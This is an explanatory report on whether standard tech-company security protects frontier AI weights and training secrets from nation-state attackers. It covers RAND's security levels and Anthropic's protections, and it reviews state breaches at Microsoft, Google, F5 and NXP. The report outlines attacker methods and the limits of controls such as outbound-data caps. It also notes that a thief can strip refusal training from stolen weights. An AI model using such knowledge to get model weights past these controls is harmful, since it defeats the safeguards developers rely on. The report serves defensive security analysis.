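# Whether ordinary technology-company security can protect advanced AI from nation-state attackers

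## What has to be protected, from whom, and what ordinary security means

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They protect their work mostly as any large, well-run technology company protects its source code and customer records. That kind of security keeps out many criminals, but it is much less clear whether it would keep out a foreign intelligence service determined to steal a model or the research behind it.

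Whether ordinary company security can protect against an intelligence service depends partly on what the service is after, because a finished model and the knowledge of how to build one are kept in different places and leak in different ways.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them more than anything else a developer owns. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and much unpublished technique. RAND cites cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. The result of all that spending is a file of weights, and whoever has it needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture,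 the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Developers keep weights in data centres, the buildings where they train and run models, but Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that some researchers still had copies on their laptops. A company cannot simply lock the weights away, because customers expect answers at any hour and a working copy has to be loaded on machines that take requests from the internet. Researchers also need to experiment with the weights, and some models run on the premises of other organisations.

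A company can reset a stolen password so that it stops working, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Even if the company trains a better model, the old one keeps running on the thief's machines, out of reach of the developer's monitoring and account bans. The thief can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart pointed out. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

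The file's huge size gives the defender one advantage. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early version of a control that uses this by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At ten megabits a second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to get out, and somebody may notice in that time.

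### Algorithmic secrets

Size does not protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and run a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among these secrets model designs, training recipes, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and methods for running it faster or getting better answers from it. This knowledge is valuable. According to the study, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

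Secret technical knowledge is also spread across nearly the whole company, including code on laptops, design documents, slides, chat channels, and the memories of researchers and executives. Some secrets take up tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them awkward to steal, but others are tiny. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak.

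Stolen weights and stolen methods also differ in how they help a thief. Weights can be used immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. A method produces no model until someone with chips, data and good engineers applies it, but it can then improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who had stolen this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new model. A state with a serious AI industry therefore has reason to want both, while a thief with fewer resources would gain more from the weights.

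### What ordinary security consists of

An engineer at a large technology company typically logs in once in the morning, through a single sign-on service for all the applications she is allowed to use. She confirms the login with a second factor, often a small hardware key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Management software on her laptop installs security patches and can block the laptop from company systems if its patches are out of date. Other software looks for programs that behave like malware and alerts the security team. She can open only the code and data she needs for her job, and the company logs what she does with the sensitive parts.

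An ordinary technology company commonly runs its email, chat, code storage and personnel records on outside business software, and it reviews each supplier's security before signing a contract. Outside auditors check the company's own controls against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The company also hires testers to attack its systems and pays bounties to strangers who find and report flaws.

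Nearly all of this appears in RAND's lists of measures for the two lowest of its five levels of protection. Most of it also appears in Anthropic's account of its own defences. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or something close to it in May 2025. It also went further in some ways. Employees who needed the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access, and company devices ran only approved software. But Anthropic described many of its controls as borrowed from other security-conscious organisations, and singled out its limit on outgoing data as more experimental.

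These measures work best against an attacker who uses known techniques and will move on to another victim if the first proves difficult. Patches fix reported flaws, and login checks catch people who have stolen a password. An audit establishes that a company runs the controls it claims to run, but does not test them against an intelligence service.

### What a state adds

A flaw that nobody has reported has no patch. Specialists call it a zero-day, since the vendor has had zero days to fix it. RAND reasons that capable attackers probably hold several at any given time, because attackers have repeatedly found such flaws years before anyone reported them. RAND also warns against a common way of estimating safety, which is to price the attack. Suppose a usable flaw in a web browser costs $500,000. That sounds like a deterrent, but a state that has already paid for the flaw can use it in many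 operations, and the extra cost of one more target is far smaller. (There is some cost, since each use risks exposing the flaw.)

States also recruit people. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and planting job applicants. A hardware key offers no protection when its rightful owner works for the attacker. Human intelligence gathering may threaten algorithmic secrets more than hacking does. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked it as their top concern, including what employees unintentionally reveal in casual conversation.

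An attacker can also get in through a developer's suppliers, by compromising the cloud services, chips, office software or large amount of free, volunteer-written code that the developer depends on and already trusts. Criminals do this too, at least with software. Tampering with hardware on its way to the customer takes manufacturing contacts or a long physical presence, and the RAND specialists rated it much harder for weak attackers.

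The last advantage is patience. A criminal gang needs income and has to worry about arrest, but intelligence officers draw a salary and are protected by their own government's law, so they can spend a year on a single company. They can sometimes intercept communications in transit, too. Intelligence agencies also run many operations. American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the *Washington Post* reported in 2013 and that RAND cites.

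Ordinary security still has some use against a state. It can force the attacker to use up a valuable vulnerability or risk a human agent, and it produces logs in which somebody may later find traces of the attack.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

State attacks range from a junior officer sending the same booby-trapped email to thousands of addresses up to an operation that a head of government follows personally. RAND's two reports therefore sort operations by their resources into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and define a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

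| Category | Whose operations | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts them |
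| OC4 | Leading cyber powers, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely thwarts most |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly thwart most |

The staffing and budget figures are rough upper limits. RAND puts insiders in the third row, even though a disgruntled employee doesn't have a million-dollar budget, because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

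The last two rows matter most for nation-state attackers, and they differ greatly. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An OC5 operation has a thousand people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, and access that their service has built up over decades. RAND also words SL5 more weakly than the other levels, and it offers no level at which a company could say that it would probably stop the most determined state.

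RAND defines each security level by which attackers it can keep out. The measures listed for each level are specialists' estimates of what that would take, and they become much more demanding at higher levels. SL2 is roughly ordinary practice done thoroughly, and RAND notes that it doesn't account for insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, behind two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how much data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and except in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Protecting secrets at the upper levels also intrudes on people's lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a duty to report relationships and, at the highest level, living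 quarters on site.

### What "adequate" can mean

Calling a company's security adequate leaves several things unspecified, most obviously the attacker. The table shows how much adequacy depends on who the attacker is.

Whether a company's security is adequate also depends on which asset it is meant to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company that considers its weights the likelier target might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its algorithmic secrets. Someone more worried about the theft of research than of any one model would consider the same company badly protected.

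How long a secret needs protection also varies. Some techniques give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them independently, so keeping them secret for a few months is enough. Other techniques stay valuable for years. Stolen model weights matter less commercially once better models are on sale, but a model that could help someone build a weapon remains a concern however old it is.

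A defence that stops most attempts may still fail eventually, because a patient attacker can try again. Suppose that each serious attempt has a 5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because both attacker and defender learn from failure, but the point still holds.

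Anthropic's security could be judged sufficient or insufficient depending on which attackers are counted. In May 2025 the company released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, which it said was meant to protect the weights against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover states that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Among insiders, the policy had earlier excluded only those who were "highly sophisticated" and "state-compromised", and Anthropic widened that exclusion in May 2025 as well, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

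Anthropic drew the line there because the standard was meant to address the danger that people with basic scientific training might use the model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to what a capable state could already do. The protection may well have been adequate against that danger. But a state might want the weights for its own industry or armed forces, and Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop it.

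Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows the same gap within a single document. The company plans to maintain or improve the 2025 protections, but it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once models can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. It declines to promise that level on its own because, it argues, a developer that held back while others pressed on could leave the world less safe.

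State hackers have broken into large technology companies. Operation Aurora, one of RAND's examples, used targeted phishing to reach trade secrets at Google and other leading American firms. But as of October 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, apart from the leaks from Meta and Mistral. States may have hardly tried, they may have tried and failed, or one may have succeeded and the victim either didn't notice or didn't disclose it.

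## Investigated breaches of large technology companies

Software companies were guarding secrets from foreign intelligence services long before frontier models existed, and some failed. Five of those breaches have a usable public record, consisting of the companies' own statements and filings and, in one case, an official US review. All the victims were large firms with plenty of security expertise, and one, F5, sells security products. In every case, the victim or later investigators attributed the breach to a state or a group working for one.

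| Breach | Way in | What the intruders took | How long | Who noticed | Not established, or not made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora: Google and others, 2009–10 | Phishing aimed at chosen employees | Intellectual property | Found in mid-December 2009; no start date announced | Google | What exactly Google lost; at the time, the Chinese government's role |
| SolarWinds operation: Microsoft, 2020 | Malicious code in a supplier's software | Source code for parts of three products | Code access from late November to December 2020 | Microsoft | When the intruders first became active inside Microsoft |
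| Storm-0558: Microsoft, 2023 | Login tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key | Email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | At least six weeks; the key may have gone two years earlier | The US State Department | How and when the group stole the key; whether it has others |
| Midnight Blizzard: Microsoft, 2023–24 | A guessed password on an old test account | Email of executives, security and legal staff; then access to source code | From late November 2023; still going on in March 2024 | Microsoft, after about seven weeks | The full extent, as of March 2024 |
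| F5, disclosed October 2025 | Not in F5's announcement | Parts of its source code, notes on undisclosed flaws, some customer data | "Long-term", without dates | F5 "learned" of it in August 2025 | The way in and the starting date |

### Aurora and SolarWinds

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) acknowledged that intruders had stolen its intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. According to Esler's *Google's response to being attacked by China* (2010), they reached Google by targeted phishing, messages written to fool particular employees. Microsoft confirmed within days that they had also used a flaw in Internet Explorer that had no patch yet, so prompt patching would not have kept them out.

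The day after Google's announcement, Villeneuve's *Google's New Approach* (2010) noted that the Chinese government's role was unclear. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives firmer evidence of a link to the state. The Board, a panel of American officials and private security experts, reported that Google's analysts had tied the group behind Aurora to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for the Chinese espionage group that broke into its customers' email in 2023. The analysts also tied the Aurora group to a 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. Tens of millions of people used login devices that relied on those keys.

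Google also told the Board that the Aurora group had wanted to know where companies kept the source code for account logins, which engineers had written it, and how the companies managed the cryptographic keys behind it. An attacker who steals login keys no longer has to break into accounts one by one. If the attribution is right, the group pursued this kind of secret for fourteen years, across at least three companies.

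The SolarWinds intruders got in through a supplier, the American company SolarWinds. They hid malicious code in an update to its network-management software, and customers installed the update as usual. The operation reached nine federal agencies and at least 100 companies, including Microsoft, according to Duo's *SolarWinds Attackers Downloaded Some Microsoft Source Code Components*. In December 2020 Microsoft noticed unusual activity in a few internal accounts. Microsoft (2020) disclosed that the intruders had used one of them to read source code, which the account did not have permission to change.

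The damage was limited. In its final account, Microsoft (2021) said that the intruders first viewed a source file in late November and kept trying to get back in until early January. They opened only a few files in most of the code repositories they entered. From a small number of repositories, they downloaded parts of the code for Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), Exchange (its email system) and Intune (its tool for managing devices). Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Microsoft forbids this practice and scans for it automatically. It checked the code, including old versions, and found no working credentials. It also found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer data.

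Ordinary practice did much of what it is supposed to do in this case, helped by the fact that Microsoft's security did not depend on keeping its source code secret. The company shares source code widely among its own engineers, in what it called an "open source-like culture". That is reasonable for an email program, which ought to stay secure even when strangers know how it works. But an intruder may steal the whole idea behind an AI developer's training code just by reading a few well-chosen files, and a ban on changing the files does nothing to prevent that.

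### The stolen signing key

When a user logs in to an email service, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request in place of a password. The provider signs the token with a cryptographic key to show it is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The Review Board called such keys the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels.

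The key that Storm-0558 used dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Even a working consumer key should have opened only consumer mail, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments, accepted the key because of a flaw in how it checked tokens. The group could therefore open what the Board called "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

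In May and June 2023 the group used this power to read the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including that of the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group deliberately limited itself, weighing what it could collect against the risk of discovery.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its analysts had built their own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", using that log. The alarm had gone off falsely before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The Board found that few if any of the other victims had paid for the log, and that few organisations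 that had it studied it closely.

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected somebody's device. After ten days, it worked out that they were making their own tokens with a Microsoft key. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how they had obtained the key, including that they had a quantum computer able to break the encryption and that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it. Nine months later, the investigation was still open and Microsoft had not confirmed any of the hypotheses.

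The best lead on how Storm-0558 stole the key was an intrusion in 2021. Microsoft had bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, in 2020, and it believes that the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's laptop. After Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, the group captured a login token from the laptop and used it to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. Between April and August 2021, it read documents there about how Microsoft manages logins. This would have been a good opportunity to steal the key, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that the theft happened then and did not have the logs to find out.

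In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key, and it realised soon afterwards that its account was wrong. It did not publish a correction until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because Microsoft could not know whether it had fixed the weakness without knowing how it lost the key, and its customers had relied on the false impression that it did know. It also remains unresolved whether the group took other keys at the same time.

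Storm-0558's theft of the key went unnoticed until the State Department detected the group using it. The group had to enter other people's mailboxes to get any value from the key, which exposed it to detection. If it did take the key in 2021, it held it for about two years before anybody knew. A thief with stolen model weights can use them without returning to the developer's systems, so the kind of alarm that exposed Storm-0558 would not detect their use.

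Luck also helped the investigation. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 had previously used better-hidden networks. Microsoft believed that an earlier disruption of those networks had forced the group onto cruder ones, which were easier to identify once the investigation began.

### What the Review Board called avoidable

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", citing a series of failures, most of them mundane.

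One problem was the age of the key. Providers regularly replace, or rotate, signing keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, but it still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It also had no alert for old keys that were still active. The Board judged that the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished the automation or built such an alert.

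Another flaw let a consumer key open business mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing both kinds of key in one place, but it did not properly update the software meant to tell them apart. The Board found that without this mistake, the intrusion would not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer. Microsoft also did not check for tokens that did not match the way it generated them. Such a check would probably have let it stop or detect the forgeries on its own.

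The Board also cited the missing logs and Microsoft's failure to detect that a laptop was compromised before connecting it to its network. It thought any one of these failings might be understandable, but that together they showed a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

The decision to stop rotating keys looks reasonable from inside a company because an outage is immediate and public and customers complain about it, while an old key causes no noticeable trouble until someone steals it. Companies that sell a service around the clock often make this kind of choice, and AI developers sell such a service too.

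By early July 2023 Microsoft had revoked the key, fixed the flaw, issued new signing keys from systems it considered safer and begun to improve its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced a broader programme, the Secure Future Initiative, and it changed its security leadership. Microsoft (2024) wrote that attackers with a state's resources were making it shift the balance between security and other business concerns. By the time of the review it had also stopped charging extra for the detailed logs that had exposed the intrusion.

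The Board also wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee the reforms themselves, and it urged the company to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially. It could not compel any of this because, as CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* pointed out, it had no regulatory or enforcement powers.

### Ordinary practice and good practice

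The Board also asked how Microsoft's competitors protected the same kind of secret, and their answers strengthen its criticism of Microsoft. Google, which rebuilt its login systems after Aurora, uses tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, where it can. A forged token is not in the database, so it fails even if its signature is valid. Amazon's cloud service gives each user separate keys and derives narrower ones from them, so that a signature authorises only one particular action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which limits what a thief can do with any one key.

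The Board described eight mechanisms, including frequent automatic key rotation and storing keys on isolated systems. Each was already used by at least one major cloud provider and would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion.

This comparison rests largely on what the providers told the Board about themselves, and the Board recommended that a government agency check every year which of these practices they follow. The Board's list includes mechanisms used by "at least one" provider, so any single provider may not have used all of them. The Board also did not report that Storm-0558 had attacked Google or Amazon in 2023 and failed. Their better designs give good reason to expect a better result against this group, but no one has yet observed one.

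Still, the comparison shows that "ordinary security" can mean either what the industry knows how to do or what a large, respected company actually does, including the automation it hasn't finished and the laptop it hasn't checked. The 2023 Microsoft breach is evidence about what companies actually do. It doesn't show that a state can defeat good commercial practice, because Microsoft wasn't following it where it mattered.

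The Board's remedies are grounds for optimism because they require no military budget or new invention, and Microsoft's competitors had already adopted them. Microsoft also had a consumer login system designed more than twenty years ago, which a young AI developer doesn't have.

But it would be a mistake to assess AI developers by the industry's best habits. Microsoft left a seven-year-old login key active even though it was one of the richest companies in the world, it sold security to governments, and the group's interest in such keys had been visible since Aurora. If lapses like that can go unfixed for years when the secret is this important, a realistic estimate of any company's security has to include some undiscovered lapses, which a patient attacker can spend years looking for.

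Most of the Board's remedies also do not carry over to model weights, because they work by making a stolen key useless or easier to detect in use. Rotating keys disables the stolen one, checking tokens against a database of those issued exposes forgeries, and using separate keys for each customer limits the damage. Stolen weights keep working, so a developer has no equivalent. Isolated storage and thorough logging do carry over, and the Board found Microsoft deficient in both. Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the theft of something as small as a key, but they might stop a theft of weights. A short algorithmic secret is closer in size to a key, so these limits would probably not protect it.

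### Midnight Blizzard and F5

In late November 2023, weeks after Microsoft announced its security initiative, Russian intelligence officers got into its corporate email by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* describes the account whose password they guessed as a legacy test account, outside the systems that serve customers. Password spraying takes only patience and luck, and a second login factor, a standard part of ordinary security, is designed to stop it.

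The old account had permissions it should not have had, and the intruders used it to read the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. They first looked for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the American government has attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft had already studied the group at length under an older name, NOBELIUM, which dates from the SolarWinds investigation.

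Microsoft detected the intrusion itself, on 12 January 2024, and disclosed it a week later. It said then that it had no evidence of access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". Seven weeks later, on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get further in, and had reached some source code and internal systems. Microsoft described the attack as ongoing in its amended filing. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that the company was still trying to evict the intruders, who had also been using stolen access data against its customers.

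The March update did not add AI systems to the list of what the group had reached. But a statement of "no evidence" a week after detection is weak reassurance, because the investigation has barely started. An AI developer that said the same about its weights, in good faith, might also have to correct itself two months later.

The Review Board did not investigate this breach, which fell outside its remit, but was troubled that the breach came only months after the Storm-0558 intrusion. The breach is also hard to explain as a failure to foresee exotic methods, because Microsoft itself stressed that the attack did not exploit any vulnerability in its products. A foreign intelligence service could read the email of Microsoft's leadership without using a zero-day.

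F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of equipment and software that large organisations use to direct and filter traffic to their applications. In October 2025, F5 announced that a state's hackers had held "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems and downloaded files, according to the statement quoted in Paganini's *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems, stealing BIG-IP source code* (2025). The hackers entered the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP, and took part of its source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. They also took some customers' configuration data, according to *F5 Security Incident*, an advisory by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

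The notes on undisclosed flaws may have been the most useful part of what the attackers stole. A state normally has to search for zero-days or buy them, but here a vendor had already found and described some in its own product. Agencies in the United States and Britain issued alerts, and a senior American official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, as Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported. A breach at one supplier can thus make it easier to break into every company that uses its products.

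According to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025), F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August and announced it on 15 October, delaying the announcement at the Justice Department's request. F5's own staff may have found the intruders, or someone else may have told the company about them. F5 blamed a nation-state without naming one. Lowenstein Sandler reported that the intrusion was later attributed to a Chinese espionage group and that independent reviewers had found no evidence of tampering with F5's code.

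Of the five breaches, this one most resembles the theft of algorithmic secrets. The intruders spent a long time in the systems where engineers work, and they took both code and what the engineers had written about it. AI developers keep their training methods in similar systems.

### Breaches reported in 2026

Comparable incidents in 2026 have so far revealed less. TechRadar's *Trellix confirms data breach* reported that an intruder had reached part of the source code of Trellix, a security company formed from McAfee Enterprise and FireEye, and that nobody outside the company knew who the intruder was or how they got in. In November, the German software company SAP was investigating a suspected attack on its source code after unknown attackers entered its account on GitHub, where companies store code, according to *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* (Jones, 2026). The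 same month, the password manager company 1Password announced that an attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to steal source code and customer account data, but not the vaults that hold customers' passwords (The Hacker News, *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach*, 2026).

Both criminals and states steal source code, so none of these breaches can be added to the table unless it is attributed to a state. They do show that attackers could reach the source code at some well-known software and security companies, and that in at least one case a single employee's account was enough.

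In a 2026 case with a suspected state attacker, the North Korean group Jade Sleet breached an Indian IT services provider through an engineer's laptop, according to The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026). The entry point was similar to the Affirmed Networks laptop, but a regional IT contractor is less comparable to a frontier AI developer than Microsoft or Google is.

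### Why these cases give no success rate

The five breaches of these capable firms don't show that a determined state usually gets in, because the cases were all selected because the attacker succeeded. A company that a state attacked and failed to enter rarely has anything to announce, and it may not know that the attack took place. A count of published breaches therefore leaves out nearly all successful defences.

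The public record also leaves out many successful attacks, because some victims never notice them and others keep quiet. Aurora hit more than two dozen companies, but only Google both confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China, according to a Council on Foreign Relations summary cited by the Board. Private security firms see much more than the public does, but they protect their clients' confidentiality. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says* reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had found that technology was the industry most targeted by foreign governments in the year to March 2026, but CrowdStrike did not identify the companies.

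The number of published thefts reveals little about how often state attacks succeed, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that victims discover half of all successful thefts and disclose half of those they discover. Five published thefts would then mean twenty actual thefts. If states had made 200 serious attempts on large technology companies over the period, their success rate would be 10%. With 2,000 attempts, it would be 1%. If only one theft in ten became public, the same five cases would mean fifty thefts, and 200 attempts would give a success rate of 25%. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which of these rates is closest to the truth. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 well-resourced operations a year, so a large number of attempts is plausible, but those operations are spread over targets of every kind.

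Microsoft accounts for three of the five breaches, so the sample is narrower than it looks. Weak security may explain this, and the Board did think Microsoft's was weak. But Microsoft also holds the email of much of the American government, so it attracts more attempts than most companies, and its failures hurt victims who can order an inquiry. The Board examined the Storm-0558 intrusion after the secretary of homeland security announced that it would. No official body has published a comparable study of a company whose defences held.

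The published cases probably also skew towards less careful intruders, since the most careful ones are the hardest to find. Storm-0558, a skilled group, was caught partly because it hid its activity less well than usual.

The five breaches show that wealth and expertise don't guarantee the safety of a company's most closely guarded secrets, even when the company knows that states are after them. The loss of the signing key is enough to establish this. The evidence is fairly direct for algorithmic secrets, since states stole source code from both Microsoft and F5.

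None of the five breaches involved the weights of a frontier model or required the intruders to move anything as large. The intruders took a key, emails and portions of source code, all small enough to hide in a company's normal traffic. These breaches therefore offer almost no evidence about whether a state could get several terabytes out of a well-monitored data centre unnoticed.

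## How many thefts go undetected or undisclosed

The number of hidden thefts depends on the share of successful thefts that victims discover (the detection rate) and the share of those discoveries that become public (the disclosure rate). Researchers can't measure either rate directly because they can't count the thefts that stay hidden. But a few breaches became public years later, through leaks and journalists, and these give some idea of what companies miss and what they keep secret. Security firms and economists have also collected figures on larger numbers of breaches.

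### Breaches that surfaced years later

| Breach | Intruders got in | Victim knew | Public learned | Who revealed it | Disputed or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel (telecoms equipment) | 2000 or earlier | 2004 | February 2012 | A former employee, in the *Wall Street Journal* | China denied involvement |
| Gemalto (SIM cards) | 2010 | Noticed attacks in 2010–11, but not whose they were | February 2015 | *The Intercept*, from the Snowden documents | Gemalto denied a mass theft of keys |
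| Google and Yahoo (links between data centres) | By January 2013 | Apparently not before the press report | October 2013 | The *Washington Post*, from the Snowden documents | Both denied giving any government access |
| Microsoft (database of software flaws) | 2013 or earlier | Early 2013 | October 2017 | Five former employees, through Reuters | Microsoft declined to discuss it |
| NXP (chips) | Late 2017 | Early 2020 | November 2023 | The Dutch newspaper *NRC* | NXP said the theft did no material damage |

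A group called Chimera was in the network of NXP, one of the largest Dutch chip makers, for more than two years without the company knowing, and it took chip designs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor. The group logged in through employees' accounts using details from earlier leaks at services such as LinkedIn and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Chinese spies had access to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems*. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reported that the group got past two-factor authentication by changing phone numbers.

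NXP's own monitoring did not catch the group. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*, the theft was discovered only because of a similar attack on the Dutch airline Transavia, whose reservation systems the hackers entered in September 2019. Innovation Origins reported that seven Taiwanese chip companies were also victims.

Google and Yahoo had even less chance of noticing that their data was being copied. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied traffic from the private links between each company's data centres. Neither company encrypted all of that traffic at the time. The agencies did not have to log in to a company machine, so there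 was no suspicious login to set off an alarm.

A tap like this would also get around the difficulty of stealing files as large as model weights, since the thief can wait for the company to send them from one site to another. Encrypting the link prevents the thief from reading what the tap collects, and Google was already extending encryption to its links when the story appeared.

Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards, noticed two sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011 but did not learn who was behind them. In 2015, *The Intercept* published a 2010 GCHQ document that described stealing the encryption keys that protect mobile calls. Six days later, Gemalto announced that an American and British operation had probably taken place. It maintained that the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys in bulk from there. That may be right, but six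 days is a short time to reconstruct intrusions that were four or five years old.

### Victims who knew and kept quiet

Nortel, once a telecommunications giant, discovered in 2004 that hackhad broken into its network. The hackers had seven top executives' passwords, including the chief executive's, and had been downloading research reports, technical papers and business plans since at least 2000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nortel Penetrated by Hackers Since at Least 2000*. Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation, later said that Nortel let the hacking continue for years after the discovery. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) reports that in 2009 he found hidden software on laptops that was still sending email to servers near Beijing. The software was so well hidden that Nortel took years to work out how far the hackers had got, according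 to *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012).

Nortel went bankrupt in 2009 and sold off its businesses. Shields said the company did not tell prospective buyers about the breach, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Snooped On Nortel For Years*, so the buyers may also have acquired infected machines. Most of this account relies on Shields's word alone, and the attribution is also uncertain. The Chinese government denied involvement, according to Datamation, and a consultant at the security firm Sophos warned against assuming that the hackers were Chinese just because of where the data went.

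In early 2013 Microsoft announced that hackers had got into a small number of its computers, in a campaign that also hit Apple, Facebook and Twitter. It did not mention that they had reached its internal database of software flaws. Five former employees told Menn (2017) about the database breach for *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013*. They said the database described critical flaws in widely used software that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Microsoft investigated whether anyone had used the stolen information in attacks, but the result was inconclusive, according to INCIBE's *Microsoft hides an attack on one of its databases*.

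Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Kept Quiet About 2013 Bug Database Hack* points out that it is unclear whether a state was behind the theft. The case is better evidence about how companies disclose thefts than about what states do. F5 announced the loss of the same kind of information after about two months, while Microsoft's customers learned of the 2013 theft from the press more than four years later.

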